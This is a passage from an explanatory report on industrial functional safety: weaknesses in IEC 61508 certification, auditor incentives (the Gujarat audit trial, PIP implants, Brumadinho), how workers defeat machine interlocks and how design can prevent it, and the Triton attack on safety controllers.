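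The draft third edition can apply to part of a safety function, but a note rules out a "final SIL statement" for that part. IEC says the new edition clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that a device achieves. Suppliers will still be able to print "SIL 3" in brochures, but buyers can cite the note against them.

Even a correct calculation for the complete function does not cover things that can only be checked at the plant, such as whether the trip setting is right, whether the installer connected the valve properly and whether anyone carries out the tests. The switch on Buncefield's Tank 912 failed because of a missing padlock, and no certificate for the switch could have shown whether the padlock was in place.

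### How assessors reach their findings

An assessment of a programmable device usually combines four kinds of evidence.

The first is a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis, or FMEDA. An analyst goes through the design component by component, lists the ways each component can fail, and decides whether each failure is safe or dangerous and whether the device would detect it. Suppose an output transistor has a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, half its failures are short circuits that keep the valve powered, and a self-test detects 99 per cent of these. The transistor then contributes

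10⁻⁸ × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻¹¹

dangerous undetected failures per hour. If the self-test detects only 90 per cent, the contribution is ten times higher. The analyst repeats this for hundreds of components and adds the results, so the total depends heavily on judgements about diagnostic coverage.

Engineers test some of those judgements by fault injection. They short a pin to ground, cut a signal or flip a bit in memory, then check that the device reaches its safe state in time. They can try only a sample of the possible faults, and they tend to choose faults already identified in the analysis.

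Assessors also audit the development process. They might pick twenty safety requirements and trace each through the design and the code to a test that passed. They check whether the staff are competent, how the company controls changes and who reviewed what. The 61508 Association offers free templates for such assessments, as described in its *What is IEC 61508?*. An audit can show that a test report exists and that its contents are plausible, but it is less good at detecting false records that a company has prepared for the auditor.

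Finally, assessors look at field experience, usually through the manufacturer's records of returned products. This is the only one of the four that reflects conditions in working plants, but manufacturers learn about only some of the failures.

### Failure rates that look too good

Returned-product records can make a device appear much more reliable than it is. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 valves that have been in service for two years on average, a total of about 175 million hours. Customers have returned ten valves with dangerous failures. Dividing ten by the total hours gives 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. With yearly testing, the PFDavg is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, in the SIL 3 band. But many plants repair a stuck valve themselves or throw it away once the warranty has ended. If customers return only one failed valve in ten, the true PFDavg is 2.5 × 10⁻³, in the SIL 2 band. Some valves may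 also have seized unnoticed because nobody has tested them yet.

A second dispute concerns cycle tests. A manufacturer can open and close a group of valves continuously until a tenth of them have failed, then convert the number of cycles into a failure rate. Machinery engineers use the conversion

λ = 0.1 × n / B₁₀

where B₁₀ is the number of cycles at which 10 per cent have failed dangerously and n the number of cycles per year. This is reasonable for a contactor that switches every few minutes. For a shutdown valve with a B₁₀ of 100,000 that moves once a year, it gives one failure in a million years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The estimate from Norwegian tests of riser valves was about 8,000 times higher. Cycle tests measure wear from movement, while shutdown valves mostly fail because they stay still and their seals stick or their stems corrode. A very low certified rate for a valve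 should therefore prompt the buyer to ask how the manufacturer obtained it.

Manufacturers can fairly reply to some of these complaints that failure rates measured in plants include failures the plant caused, such as those from contaminated air supplies and poor lubrication. A certificate can legitimately give the rate for a well-maintained valve in clean service, but it is a mistake to apply that rate to a plant where valves are poorly maintained and the service is dirty.

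Claims that a product is proven in use have the same weakness as records of returned products. IEC says the third edition will include a revised annex on such claims, with new explanations and examples.

### Independence and payment

IEC 61508 requires assessors to be more independent as the SIL rises. According to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, the 2010 edition accepts an independent person at SIL 1 but requires an independent organisation at SIL 4. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the required independence depends on factors such as how novel and complex the design is. A separate department of the manufacturer may be enough at SIL 3, so the standard does not always require an outside certifier even at that level. IEC 61511 is less strict and does not tie independence to the SIL, according to ABB.

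The draft third edition adds a mandatory annex on independence, with separate tables of minimum levels for verification, validation, and audit and assessment. The version that went to the final vote also has more detailed requirements on people's competence, according to IEC's list of changes, which includes nothing about who selects or pays the assessor. Certifiers already sell independence as a service. Intertek (2026), for example, offers to act as the independent organisation for projects at SIL 3 and above.

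The manufacturer usually chooses the certifier and pays its fee. A certifier that refuses too many certificates may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. But one that is too lenient could lose its accreditation and reputation in a scandal, and plant operators may stop accepting its certificates. The best experimental evidence on which pressure is stronger comes from pollution audits.

### The Gujarat trial

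In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its emissions in three seasons of the year. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and get a new licence every two years, barred firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify auditors for false reports.

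Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into a treatment group of 233 and a control group of 240, and ran the trial for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The control plants kept the old system. For the treatment plants, the researchers made four changes:

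- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Control plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was too little to cover a full set of measurements at most plants.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically within about ten days.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely the reported readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

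In the control group, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often just below it. The treatment reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully for the treatment plants. This suggests that the result came from the incentives changing auditors' behaviour, not from attracting more honest firms.

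About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think these plants cut emissions because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports, and the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst violations.

The trial tested the four changes together, so its results do not separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. For instance, repeated measurements alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to be rehired, and a higher fee alone would not stop a plant from making side payments. The earlier safeguards of rotation, qualifications and the threat of disqualification had not prevented widespread false reporting.

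The Gujarat trial shows that payment by the audited company can corrupt a system that looks well regulated on paper, but the result does not transfer directly to safety certificates. The Gujarat audits were so cheap that some auditors probably took no measurements, whereas certifying a safety PLC is a long technical project that leaves extensive records. The plants were also small or medium-sized, and about 30 per cent of them submitted no report in a given year.

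### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants with a CE mark. TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, approved the company's quality system in 1997 and its design file in 2004. The file named an authorised gel, but from October 2002 PIP filled many implants with a different one. The French health regulator discovered this in an inspection in March 2010.

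The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, describes the evidence that the auditors missed. PIP bought none of the authorised gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants of that model that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. It deleted the records of its unauthorised gel purchases from its database but did not falsify the entries for the authorised gel. The auditors checked the purchasing department during their visits from November 2004 onwards. Employees hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so the lower court concluded that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud.

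TÜV Rheinland argues that it was itself a victim. It says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its task was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that PIP supplied extensive false documentation. Criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of defrauding both the certifier and patients. TÜV Rheinland also argued in court that reported ruptures had stayed near the average for other makers' implants until late 2009, so complaints gave no early warning.

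The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps once there is evidence that a device may not comply. National courts have applied this differently. German courts rejected every claim, in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023).

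French courts have been more favourable to the claimants. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duty of vigilance, because the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly. But it overturned the order to compensate all the claimants, because the lower court had held the certifier responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began and before any audit could have revealed it. It sent the case to the appeal court in Lyon to settle the compensation. Two further rulings in 2024 confirmed that the certifier could be liable (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

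The case shows buyers of safety devices the limits of certifying a design and a quality system. A valve maker could likewise submit a good prototype and later change the seal material, and the certificate would still describe the prototype.

### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, and a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable. More than 1,500 claimants are seeking about €600 million from TÜV SÜD in a Munich court, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) by Pogust Goodhead, the law firm representing them. The claimants allege that TÜV SÜD allowed certificates to be issued despite known risks. They also argue that refusing the certificate would have led to evacuations and limits on the mine's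 operation. If so, the certificate acted as a kind of permissive for the whole site. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility.

The Munich court has not yet decided the case. In May 2026 it announced that it would hear a technical expert and witnesses, including TÜV SÜD employees, and hearings resumed on 2 December, according to Abendzeitung's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter* (2026). In Brazil, criminal hearings involving Vale and TÜV SÜD began in February 2026, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026). Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026) reports that in April a higher court allowed the case against Vale's former chief executive to resume. German prosecutors have not brought charges, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* by the human rights organisation ECCHR.

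The case cannot establish that commercial pressure corrupted the certificate until the courts have examined the evidence. Certifying the stability of a single ageing dam also differs from certifying a mass-produced device, because the dam's condition changes and requires a fresh judgement.

### Possible remedies

The Gujarat package could be adapted to safety devices. Manufacturers would pay a fixed fee into a central fund, an accreditation body would assign a certifier at random, and a second certifier would repeat part of a random sample of assessments. The second certifier could repeat an FMEDA or a fault-injection test, but could not check a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour within ten days. Checking that rate would require years of records from plants.

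Random assignment might select a less competent assessor, because few understand the most complex controllers. Manufacturers could also avoid it. A court had made the audits in Gujarat compulsory, but most IEC 61508 certificates are voluntary, so a manufacturer that disliked its assigned certifier could go to another or declare conformity itself. The scheme would therefore need a legal requirement or an agreement among large buyers.

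Unannounced visits are easier to introduce. The EU's medical device regulation of 2017 requires notified bodies to make at least one every five years. The PIP judgment supports such visits because the concealment depended on advance notice, but this is only one case of fraud. They would be more useful against changes in production than against optimistic failure rates, which a manufacturer can defend openly.

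Liability gives certifiers a financial reason to be careful without reorganising the market. In February 2023 a French appeal court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). The same court had accepted the cases of 13,456 claimants in 2021 (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021), who would receive about €223 million in total at that average. But the outcome has depended on the country, and claims take many years. The Gujarat auditors faced a much smaller but faster financial consequence, since their fee for each audit could differ by up to 17,500 rupees. Duflo and colleagues found non-experimental evidence that this made their reports more accurate.

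## Bypassing and defeating of interlocks by their users

A guard switch with a valid certificate protects nobody if the machine's users have disabled it. A bypass is an authorised, normally temporary suspension of a safety function, whereas defeat means disabling or circumventing it without authorisation. The switch may be in the same condition either way, but a bypass is safer because somebody has decided how long it may last and what will protect people in the meantime.

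### What a proper bypass includes

Suppose a technician has to replace a pressure transmitter while a plant is running. Disconnecting it would trip the plant, so the technician needs a bypass. On a well-run site, the bypass requires a permit that lists the safety function, the reason, the person who approved it and the time limit. Until the bypass ends, something else has to protect the plant, such as an operator who watches a second gauge and can close the feed valve by hand. A log records the start and finish, and a light in the control room stays on until the technician restores the function.

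The shutdown function from the earlier examples, with a PFDavg of 3.5 × 10⁻³, shows why the time limit matters. Bypassing it for 24 hours a year with no substitute adds 24/8,760, or 2.7 × 10⁻³. At about 57 hours a year, the total reaches 10⁻² and the function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. With a substitute that works nine times out of ten, the same drop takes about 570 hours of bypass a year.

Some companies authorise bypasses without any of these controls. Automation World's *The Psychology Behind Safety* quotes a safety specialist who has seen companies give maintenance staff a "cheater key" for interlocked guards and train them to use it. Using the key is not strictly defeat, because management has approved it, but it is about as dangerous if technicians carry the key on their key rings and use it every day with no time limit or log.

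### German estimates of how common defeat is

Accident records rarely show whether somebody had defeated a safeguard. German insurers recorded 676,690 non-fatal machine accidents between 1996 and 2000 but had no code for this. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues therefore surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines with defeated safeguards for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006).

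The full report, available from the German accident insurers' umbrella body (DGUV), covers 940 completed questionnaires from 2004. About 65 per cent came from inspectors and company safety specialists, and the rest from other people on the insurers' training courses. Respondents estimated on average that just under 37 per cent of protective devices were out of action permanently or some of the time. The company safety specialists' estimate was lower, at just under a third.

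A DGUV press release applied the figure to "at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines". That is a misreading, because the questionnaire, which DGUV reproduced, asked what percentage of protective devices people had defeated. The study was also limited to metalworking. The difference between devices and machines matters because a machine often has several protective devices. If every machine had three, and users defeated 37 per cent of them at random, about 75 per cent of machines would have at least one defeated device. The share of machines would be as low as 37 per cent only if every machine with one defeated device had all three defeated.

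DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a second survey, which did ask about machines. The survey ran until 2022 and had 839 respondents, mostly safety specialists. The table compares the two surveys. Its 2004 split between permanent and temporary defeat comes from *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006).

| | 2004 survey | 2020–22 survey |
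|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| How the researchers found them | Training courses and inspection services | Trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media |
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| Percentage of | Protective devices | Machines |
| Permanently defeated | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily defeated | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

All these percentages are experts' estimates rather than counts of machines. Answers in the later survey varied widely, and people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to respond.

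The injury figures are even less certain. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) cites the later survey for an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from defeated safeguards. But none of the survey's 16 questions asked for a number of injuries, so the estimate must rely on other data or assumptions. In the 2004 survey, respondents blamed defeated safeguards for nearly a quarter of machine accidents. The accident records cannot confirm this. In about 9 per cent of the accidents from 1996 to 2000, an operator reached into a machine or approached it improperly, but defeated safeguards may also have contributed to accidents in other categories.

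### Whether defeat has declined

The later survey's total is ten percentage points lower, but the difference doesn't reliably measure any fall in defeat, because the surveys covered different industries, recruited people differently and asked about different things. The lower figure still hints at a decline, because the later survey counted machines rather than devices, which should normally give a higher percentage.

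The closest comparison is between metalworking in 2004 and the wood and metal industries in the later survey. The English version of the later report gives 39.6 per cent of machines, while DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, the German original, gives 29.6 per cent. The German figure, which is more likely to be correct, suggests an improvement since 2004, whereas the English figure suggests a deterioration.

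When the later survey asked about the trend directly, 57.3 per cent of respondents thought that defeat had become less common over ten years, 18.5 per cent thought it had become more common, and the rest saw no change. These answers are better evidence of a decline than the difference between the totals, but they depend on memory, and many respondents were responsible for preventing defeat and may have preferred to see progress.

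### Two hundred defeated machines

The 2004 researchers learned more about the reasons for defeat from individual machines. Inspectors filled in a longer questionnaire when they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit or when staff told them about one. DGUV reports these results for 202 machines:

- Disabling the safeguard had taken about 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of cases needed no specially made or purchased tool.
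- When people had disabled a safeguard for a particular task, they left it disabled during automatic production in 69 per cent of cases.
- Almost 60 per cent of the companies tolerated the defeat.
- In 19 cases the manufacturer's own installers or service staff had shown how to do it.

The machines were not especially old. According to the report, 58 per cent dated from 1995 or later and about half had a CE mark, although the press release said "the great majority".

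Twenty-seven accidents and 13 near misses had occurred on these machines, but the defeated safeguards did not necessarily cause them all. The sample also over-represents defeats that an inspector can see, compared with those hidden in software. Its main weakness is that it contains no machines with intact safeguards, so it can show what defeated machines have in common but not whether other machines share those features.

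### Why people defeat safeguards

The usual explanation is that people defeat safeguards mainly when the safeguards obstruct their work. In the later survey, 63.3 per cent of respondents named fault-finding and fault clearance among the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards. Set-up and adjustment followed at 52.1 per cent and repair at 51.1 per cent. Workers doing these jobs often need to see or reach moving parts that guards block off.

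British research found similar reasons. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* summarises a study (RR974) of computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools. Operators commonly defeated interlocks while setting up the machine, trying out a new program, removing metal chips or smoothing rough edges. Operators and managers regarded this as the norm. HSE warns that the study was small and may not represent British engineering as a whole.

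Procter's *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* gives more of the operators' reasons. Flying chips scratched the guard windows until the work was hard to see, and some large workpieces did not fit behind the guards at all. Operators knew the machines were dangerous but thought experience would keep them safe. Procter runs a company that makes guards, so he has a commercial interest in blaming poor guard design.

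The operators' confidence is understandable, because disabling a guard brings an immediate benefit and injuries are rare. For example, an operator might clear ten jams a shift and work 220 shifts a year. If disabling the guard saves two minutes per jam, the operator gains 20 minutes a shift. If each jam then carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury, the operator can expect one injury in about 45 years. Most operators would retire unhurt and believe they had been right. A company with 200 such operators would have four or five injuries a year.

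The German inspectors rated the danger from the defeated safeguards at 4.23 on average, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while the operators rated it at 2.53. Nearly 90 per cent of the operators knew somebody had disabled a safeguard on their machine, but only 7 per cent felt unsafe.

DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) describes how the defeating of interlocks perpetuates itself. As long as nobody gets hurt, the company using the machine tolerates it and does not complain to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then sees no reason to improve the next model, which obstructs its users in the same way.

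### How well the incentive account fits

The difference between types of safeguard offers some support for this explanation. In the later survey, 45.4 per cent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 14.9 per cent for devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls. DGUV thinks this is because these devices get in the way less, but they may also be harder to defeat or less common.

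Other results fit less well. Among the 202 machines, 60 to 70 per cent of those whose safeguards were defeated for automatic operation or set-up did offer a safe way to do the job. About 29 per cent of the operators saw themselves as brave and willingly accepted the extra risk, and almost a third regarded the safeguard as unnecessary harassment. Attitudes therefore seem to matter too, although operators may have adopted them to justify a habit that began as a convenience.

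DGUV replies that supposedly safe methods often have drawbacks, such as slowing the work. This is plausible, but it could make the explanation impossible to refute, because one can find some drawback in any safeguard after somebody has defeated it. A fair test would rate how much each safeguard obstructs the work before checking which ones people had defeated.

*Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool* (Haghighi, 2020), a doctoral thesis from Montréal, presents a tool for rating how likely people are to bypass a machine's safeguards. It draws 72 possible incentives for bypassing from the literature and sorts them into five groups: ergonomics, productivity, the machine or its safeguards, behaviour, and the company's climate. The assessor identifies which incentives apply to a task, and the tool rates the probability of defeat as low, moderate,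 significant or high. Five safety practitioners at four Quebec manufacturers tried it on 18 machines and 37 activities and reported 82 per cent satisfaction. Their satisfaction does not show that the tool predicts defeat accurately or makes it less common.

### Formosa Plastics, Illiopolis, 2004

People can also defeat an interlock by mistake. On 23 April 2004, an explosion destroyed much of a Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, killing five workers and seriously injuring three. The operator concerned was among the dead, so CSB's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) reconstructs what most likely happened from interviews and the positions of valves and hoses.

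The factory made PVC by heating vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, under pressure. The operator had been washing out an empty reactor, D306, and went to the floor below to drain the water. There the operator apparently walked to D310 by mistake. D310 was in the same position in another group of four reactors and was in the middle of a batch.

The bottom valve on reactor D310 would not open because an interlock kept it shut whenever the pressure exceeded 10 psi, and the pressure was about 70 psi. The operator, who probably thought that the reactor contained only water and that the valve was faulty, connected an emergency air hose directly to the valve's actuator. This overrode the interlock and opened the valve, and about 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped.

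The factory's previous owner, Borden Chemical, had provided the hose for a different emergency. If the pressure in a reactor rose too far, operators were supposed to connect that reactor to an empty one. This would relieve the pressure without releasing vinyl chloride into the atmosphere, a release the company would have had to report to the authorities. The procedure required opening the bottom valve at high pressure, so Borden fitted quick-connect air hoses that could override the interlock.

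The rules required a supervisor to authorise each use of the hose but not to be present. According to the shift supervisor, the operator did not ask permission or tell anyone. The other workers therefore probably assumed that equipment had failed. They stayed to reduce the pressure and were still at the controls when the vapour exploded.

Both owners had received warnings. A 1992 hazard analysis recommended that a supervisor witness each bypass, but the rule still did not require this in 2004. In February 2004, another operator at the factory used the hose without permission and emptied the wrong reactor, releasing vinyl chloride through a vent. Formosa retrained its operators and set a 1 April deadline for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the explosion happened 22 days after the deadline.

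Incentives explain part of this accident. The operator had no reason to want an unprotected reactor, but connecting the hose was easier than finding out why the valve would not open. Checking the reactor's status meant climbing the stairs, because operators on the lower floor did not normally carry radios. Formosa had also abolished the group leaders who used to help with such problems.

### Bayer CropScience, Institute, 2008

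The Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, made the pesticide methomyl and treated the leftover residue in a separate vessel. An interlock was supposed to keep residue out until the vessel contained clean solvent at the minimum safe temperature. In August 2008, while restarting the methomyl unit, staff deliberately overrode the interlock and added residue too early. A runaway reaction burst the vessel, and two workers died.

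ISHN's *CSB failures haste caused fireball in W V*, a trade magazine's account of the official investigation, calls an interlock override a principal cause of the fireball at Institute, West Virginia. Process plants usually provide ways to override interlocks because technicians need them for commissioning and repairs. At Institute, the vessel's heater had long had difficulty reaching the required temperature, so overriding the interlock had become a way to start the unit.

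Staff also discovered, after the start-up had begun, that some critical equipment and instruments had not been installed. The system for detecting methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands at Bhopal in India in 1984, was out of service. Bayer's emergency staff assumed the system was working and said that none of the gas had escaped.

### Making interlocks harder to defeat

Engineering Update's *How to prevent operator bypass* notes that ISO 14119, the standard for guard interlocks, requires machine builders to consider why someone might want to defeat an interlock. DGUV advises designers to remove the incentive first and to make defeat harder only where some incentive remains.

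A coded switch is harder to defeat because it accepts only certain actuators, whereas an ordinary switch responds to any actuator of the same model, including a spare. The standard classes the coding as high if there are more than 1,000 possible codes. Coding blocks the use of a spare actuator, but a determined person may find another way. *Dangers of bypassing safety devices*, an alert from the South Australian regulator SafeWork SA, shows why simple switches are a problem. It describes a worker who became trapped in a CNC machine and broke several ribs after somebody had overridden the door interlock with a home-made metal key.

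Another way to deter bypassing is a start-up test, in which the machine will not run until someone opens and closes the guard and the switch responds. Anyone who has disabled the switch must restore it for the test and disable it again afterwards. An Engineering Update article calls such tests surprisingly effective, but it promotes a switch manufacturer's products.

The evidence for all these devices is mostly opinion. In the later German survey, 53.5 per cent of respondents named safeguards that are harder to defeat as especially helpful. The most frequent choice, at 72.4 per cent, was "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can distinguish people from machinery and controllers that detect defeat. Neither figure comes from comparing machines with and without the safeguards.

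If controllers recorded each time a guard opens, researchers could use the records to count machines with defeated interlocks instead of asking experts to guess. For example, if a guard has to be opened every day for cleaning but its switch has registered no opening for a month, somebody has probably disabled the switch.

### Making defeat unnecessary

Special operating modes let people do necessary work with a guard open while other measures protect them. In a typical set-up mode, the machine moves slowly and only while the operator holds down a button. This reduces output, but the operator can see the tool and stop it by releasing the button.

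To find out where such modes are needed, designers can use an assessment matrix that DGUV's research institute developed and ISO 14119 includes. They list every task on the machine, check whether a worker can do it without defeating the safeguard, and note what the worker would gain by defeating it. A simplified example for a milling machine might look like this:

| Task | Possible with the guard working? | Gain from defeating it | Possible remedy |
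|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a tool | No | The job becomes possible | Slow set-up mode with the guard open |
| Watching the first cut | Yes, but the window is scratched | A clear view | Replaceable window or a camera |
| Removing chips | Yes, after stopping | Two minutes each time | Automatic chip removal |
| Normal production | Yes | None | None needed |

In this example, the operator has no incentive to defeat the guard during production, but may disable it to set a tool and then leave it disabled when production resumes. A task done once a month can therefore leave a machine unprotected for the whole month.

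DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* links to a web application for making this assessment and states that companies must not operate machines that give workers a high incentive to defeat the safeguards. Designers can use the matrix to find a missing operating mode before the machine is built, when it is cheapest to add. This depends on designers knowing what workers actually do, but in more than half of the 2004 cases the company had not considered the wishes of operators or maintenance staff when buying the machine.

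The strongest evidence for special modes is that 30 to 40 per cent of machines whose interlocks were defeated for automatic operation or set-up offered no safe way to do the job. A suitable mode would remove the need to defeat the interlocks on those machines, but people might still do it, since they also defeated interlocks on machines that had a safe method. No published trial has added a mode to a group of machines and measured how much less often people then defeated the interlocks.

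### Controlling the means of bypass

Formosa's other plants show how hard it is to control bypasses with keys and permissions. In 2003, an operator at the plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, emptied the wrong reactor. Formosa then locked all the reactor drain valves there and gave only supervisors access to the keys.

At Delaware City, each bottom valve had two locks. The cleaning operator held one key and the control room operator held the other, which should have meant two people checked each opening. But company policy was to hand over the second key in the control room, so that somebody always stayed at the controls. The control room operator therefore approved openings without seeing which valve would be opened. In May 2005, a year after the Illiopolis explosion, a cleaning operator took both keys to the wrong reactor and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

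A trapped-key system could have prevented this mistake. Each reactor would release its key only at low pressure, and the key would fit only that reactor's valve, so the key for an empty reactor could not open the valve on a full one. An emergency transfer at high pressure would still need a separate bypass, with a supervisor present.

A log and an alarm together can make a bypass visible to everyone else, though a log cannot stop somebody from opening the wrong valve. With an alarm on the air hose at Illiopolis, the workers upstairs might have known why the pressure was falling. Engineers can also use logs to find poor design. If staff bypass the same function 40 times a year, perhaps because of spurious trips, stricter permits will not fix the cause. These arguments rest on individual accidents and on reasoning, not on comparisons between plants.

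### What managers can do

DGUV reports that the later German survey found defeated safeguards on 33 per cent of machines in companies where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9 per cent in companies where they did not. In the companies that tolerated it, 36.8 per cent of respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard, compared with 17.9 per cent in the others.

This does not prove that tolerance causes accidents. The survey asked whether a superior had known about a defeated safeguard, and DGUV treated that knowledge as tolerance. A superior may have learned about the defeat only because of the accident. Company size may also explain some of the difference in defeat rates. In companies with fewer than 50 employees, superiors were more likely to know about defeat, and 37.1 per cent of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 23.1 per cent in large companies.

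Managers decide which machines to buy, how much time workers have and whether anyone restores a disabled guard. Two thirds of respondents named clear management commitment as an especially effective measure. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Otto, 2022) calls supervisors the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to defeat.

Managers can also be criminally liable. DGUV describes a German case in which somebody had removed a light barrier from a glass-grinding machine and an apprentice died. The court imposed a prison sentence and a fine on the company's management for tolerating the removal.

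## Deliberate attacks on safety controllers

A worker who disables a guard switch to finish a job hopes to avoid an accident, but an attacker may want to cause one. The attacker can disable a safety function and then create the demand for it. Reliability calculations leave this case out because they treat faults and demands as unrelated events.

### Random faults and chosen faults

With one demand every ten years, the shutdown function in the earlier examples, whose PFDavg is 3.5 × 10⁻³, has an expected accident rate of

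0.1 × 3.5 × 10⁻³ = 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year,

or one accident in about 2,900 years. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody breaks into the plant's network, disables the function and overheats the reactor. The total becomes

3.5 × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³ = 1.35 × 10⁻³ a year,

nearly four times as high. Making the function ten times more reliable would reduce the total only to about 1.04 × 10⁻³, because PFDavg does not appear in the second term.

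The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and nobody has a sound way to measure the real figure. Valves of one type fail at a fairly steady rate, so past failures help predict future ones. But an attack that works at one plant may work the next day at every plant with the same controller, or stop working once the manufacturer fixes the flaw.

The usual defences against hidden failures are also weaker against an attacker. A self-test that detects 99 per cent of dangerous failures is little help if the attacker can choose from the other 1 per cent. Three processors with the same firmware share its flaws, so the beta factor for an attack may be close to 1. Malicious code, unlike a seized valve, can respond correctly during a proof test and fail afterwards.

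Degrading a safety system does not make a correctly working process malfunction, as noted in an American analysis quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. To cause an accident, an attacker who disables a safety function must also upset the process or wait for it to go wrong. If the function in the example stayed disabled and unnoticed for a year, the chance of the process needing it in that time would be about 10 per cent.

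### Triton

The best-documented attack on a safety system took place in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. American officials have not named the plant, but Hart Energy says earlier reports identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea. The plant's emergency shutdown system used Triconex controllers from Schneider Electric.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the attackers moved through the company's office and control networks to the safety system and installed malicious code now known as Triton. The code altered the controllers' firmware in memory and gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. According to the indictment summarised in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the attackers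 wanted to stop the system from protecting the plant while everything appeared normal.

Bugs in the malicious code spoiled this plan. Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intruders. The FBI dates the attacks to June and August 2017, and the indictment describes two emergency shutdowns. The first shutdown evidently did not end the attack, perhaps because an unexplained shutdown looks like a spurious trip.

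The British government's statement, reproduced by the Government of Jersey, reports that the plant was down for over a week. It describes the shutdown as apparently accidental and the intended result as highly dangerous, possibly an explosion. Britain and the United States both hold a Russian state research institute responsible. The United States has charged one of the institute's employees, but the charges have not been proven. The indictment also alleges that in 2018 the attackers researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them.

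The controllers' fail-safe design shut the plant down, which lost a week of production but may have prevented an explosion. But the attackers' code was faulty. Working code might not have triggered a shutdown, so the case is poor evidence that the same design would stop a more careful attacker.

### What the certificate had and had not covered

An outside body had certified the Triconex controllers for safety functions up to SIL 3. Such a certificate covers hardware failures and the development process, and nothing in the official accounts contradicts it on either. The controllers did go to their safe state when they detected something wrong. But the certificate did not cover their resistance to someone who had reached the safety network and was trying to replace their firmware.

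Both the product and the plant had weaknesses. Schneider Electric later had to correct a vulnerability in the firmware. At the plant, the attackers could reach the safety system from the office network, and according to Schneider Electric, staff had left the controllers' key switches in the position that permits reprogramming. Leaving the keys in that position saves engineers a walk to the cabinet, much as defeating a guard switch saves machine operators time.

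The manufacturer's installation guide already had a section on security. The FBI now recommends similar precautions for safety systems of every brand:

- Put the safety system on an isolated network, and never connect its engineering workstations to any other.
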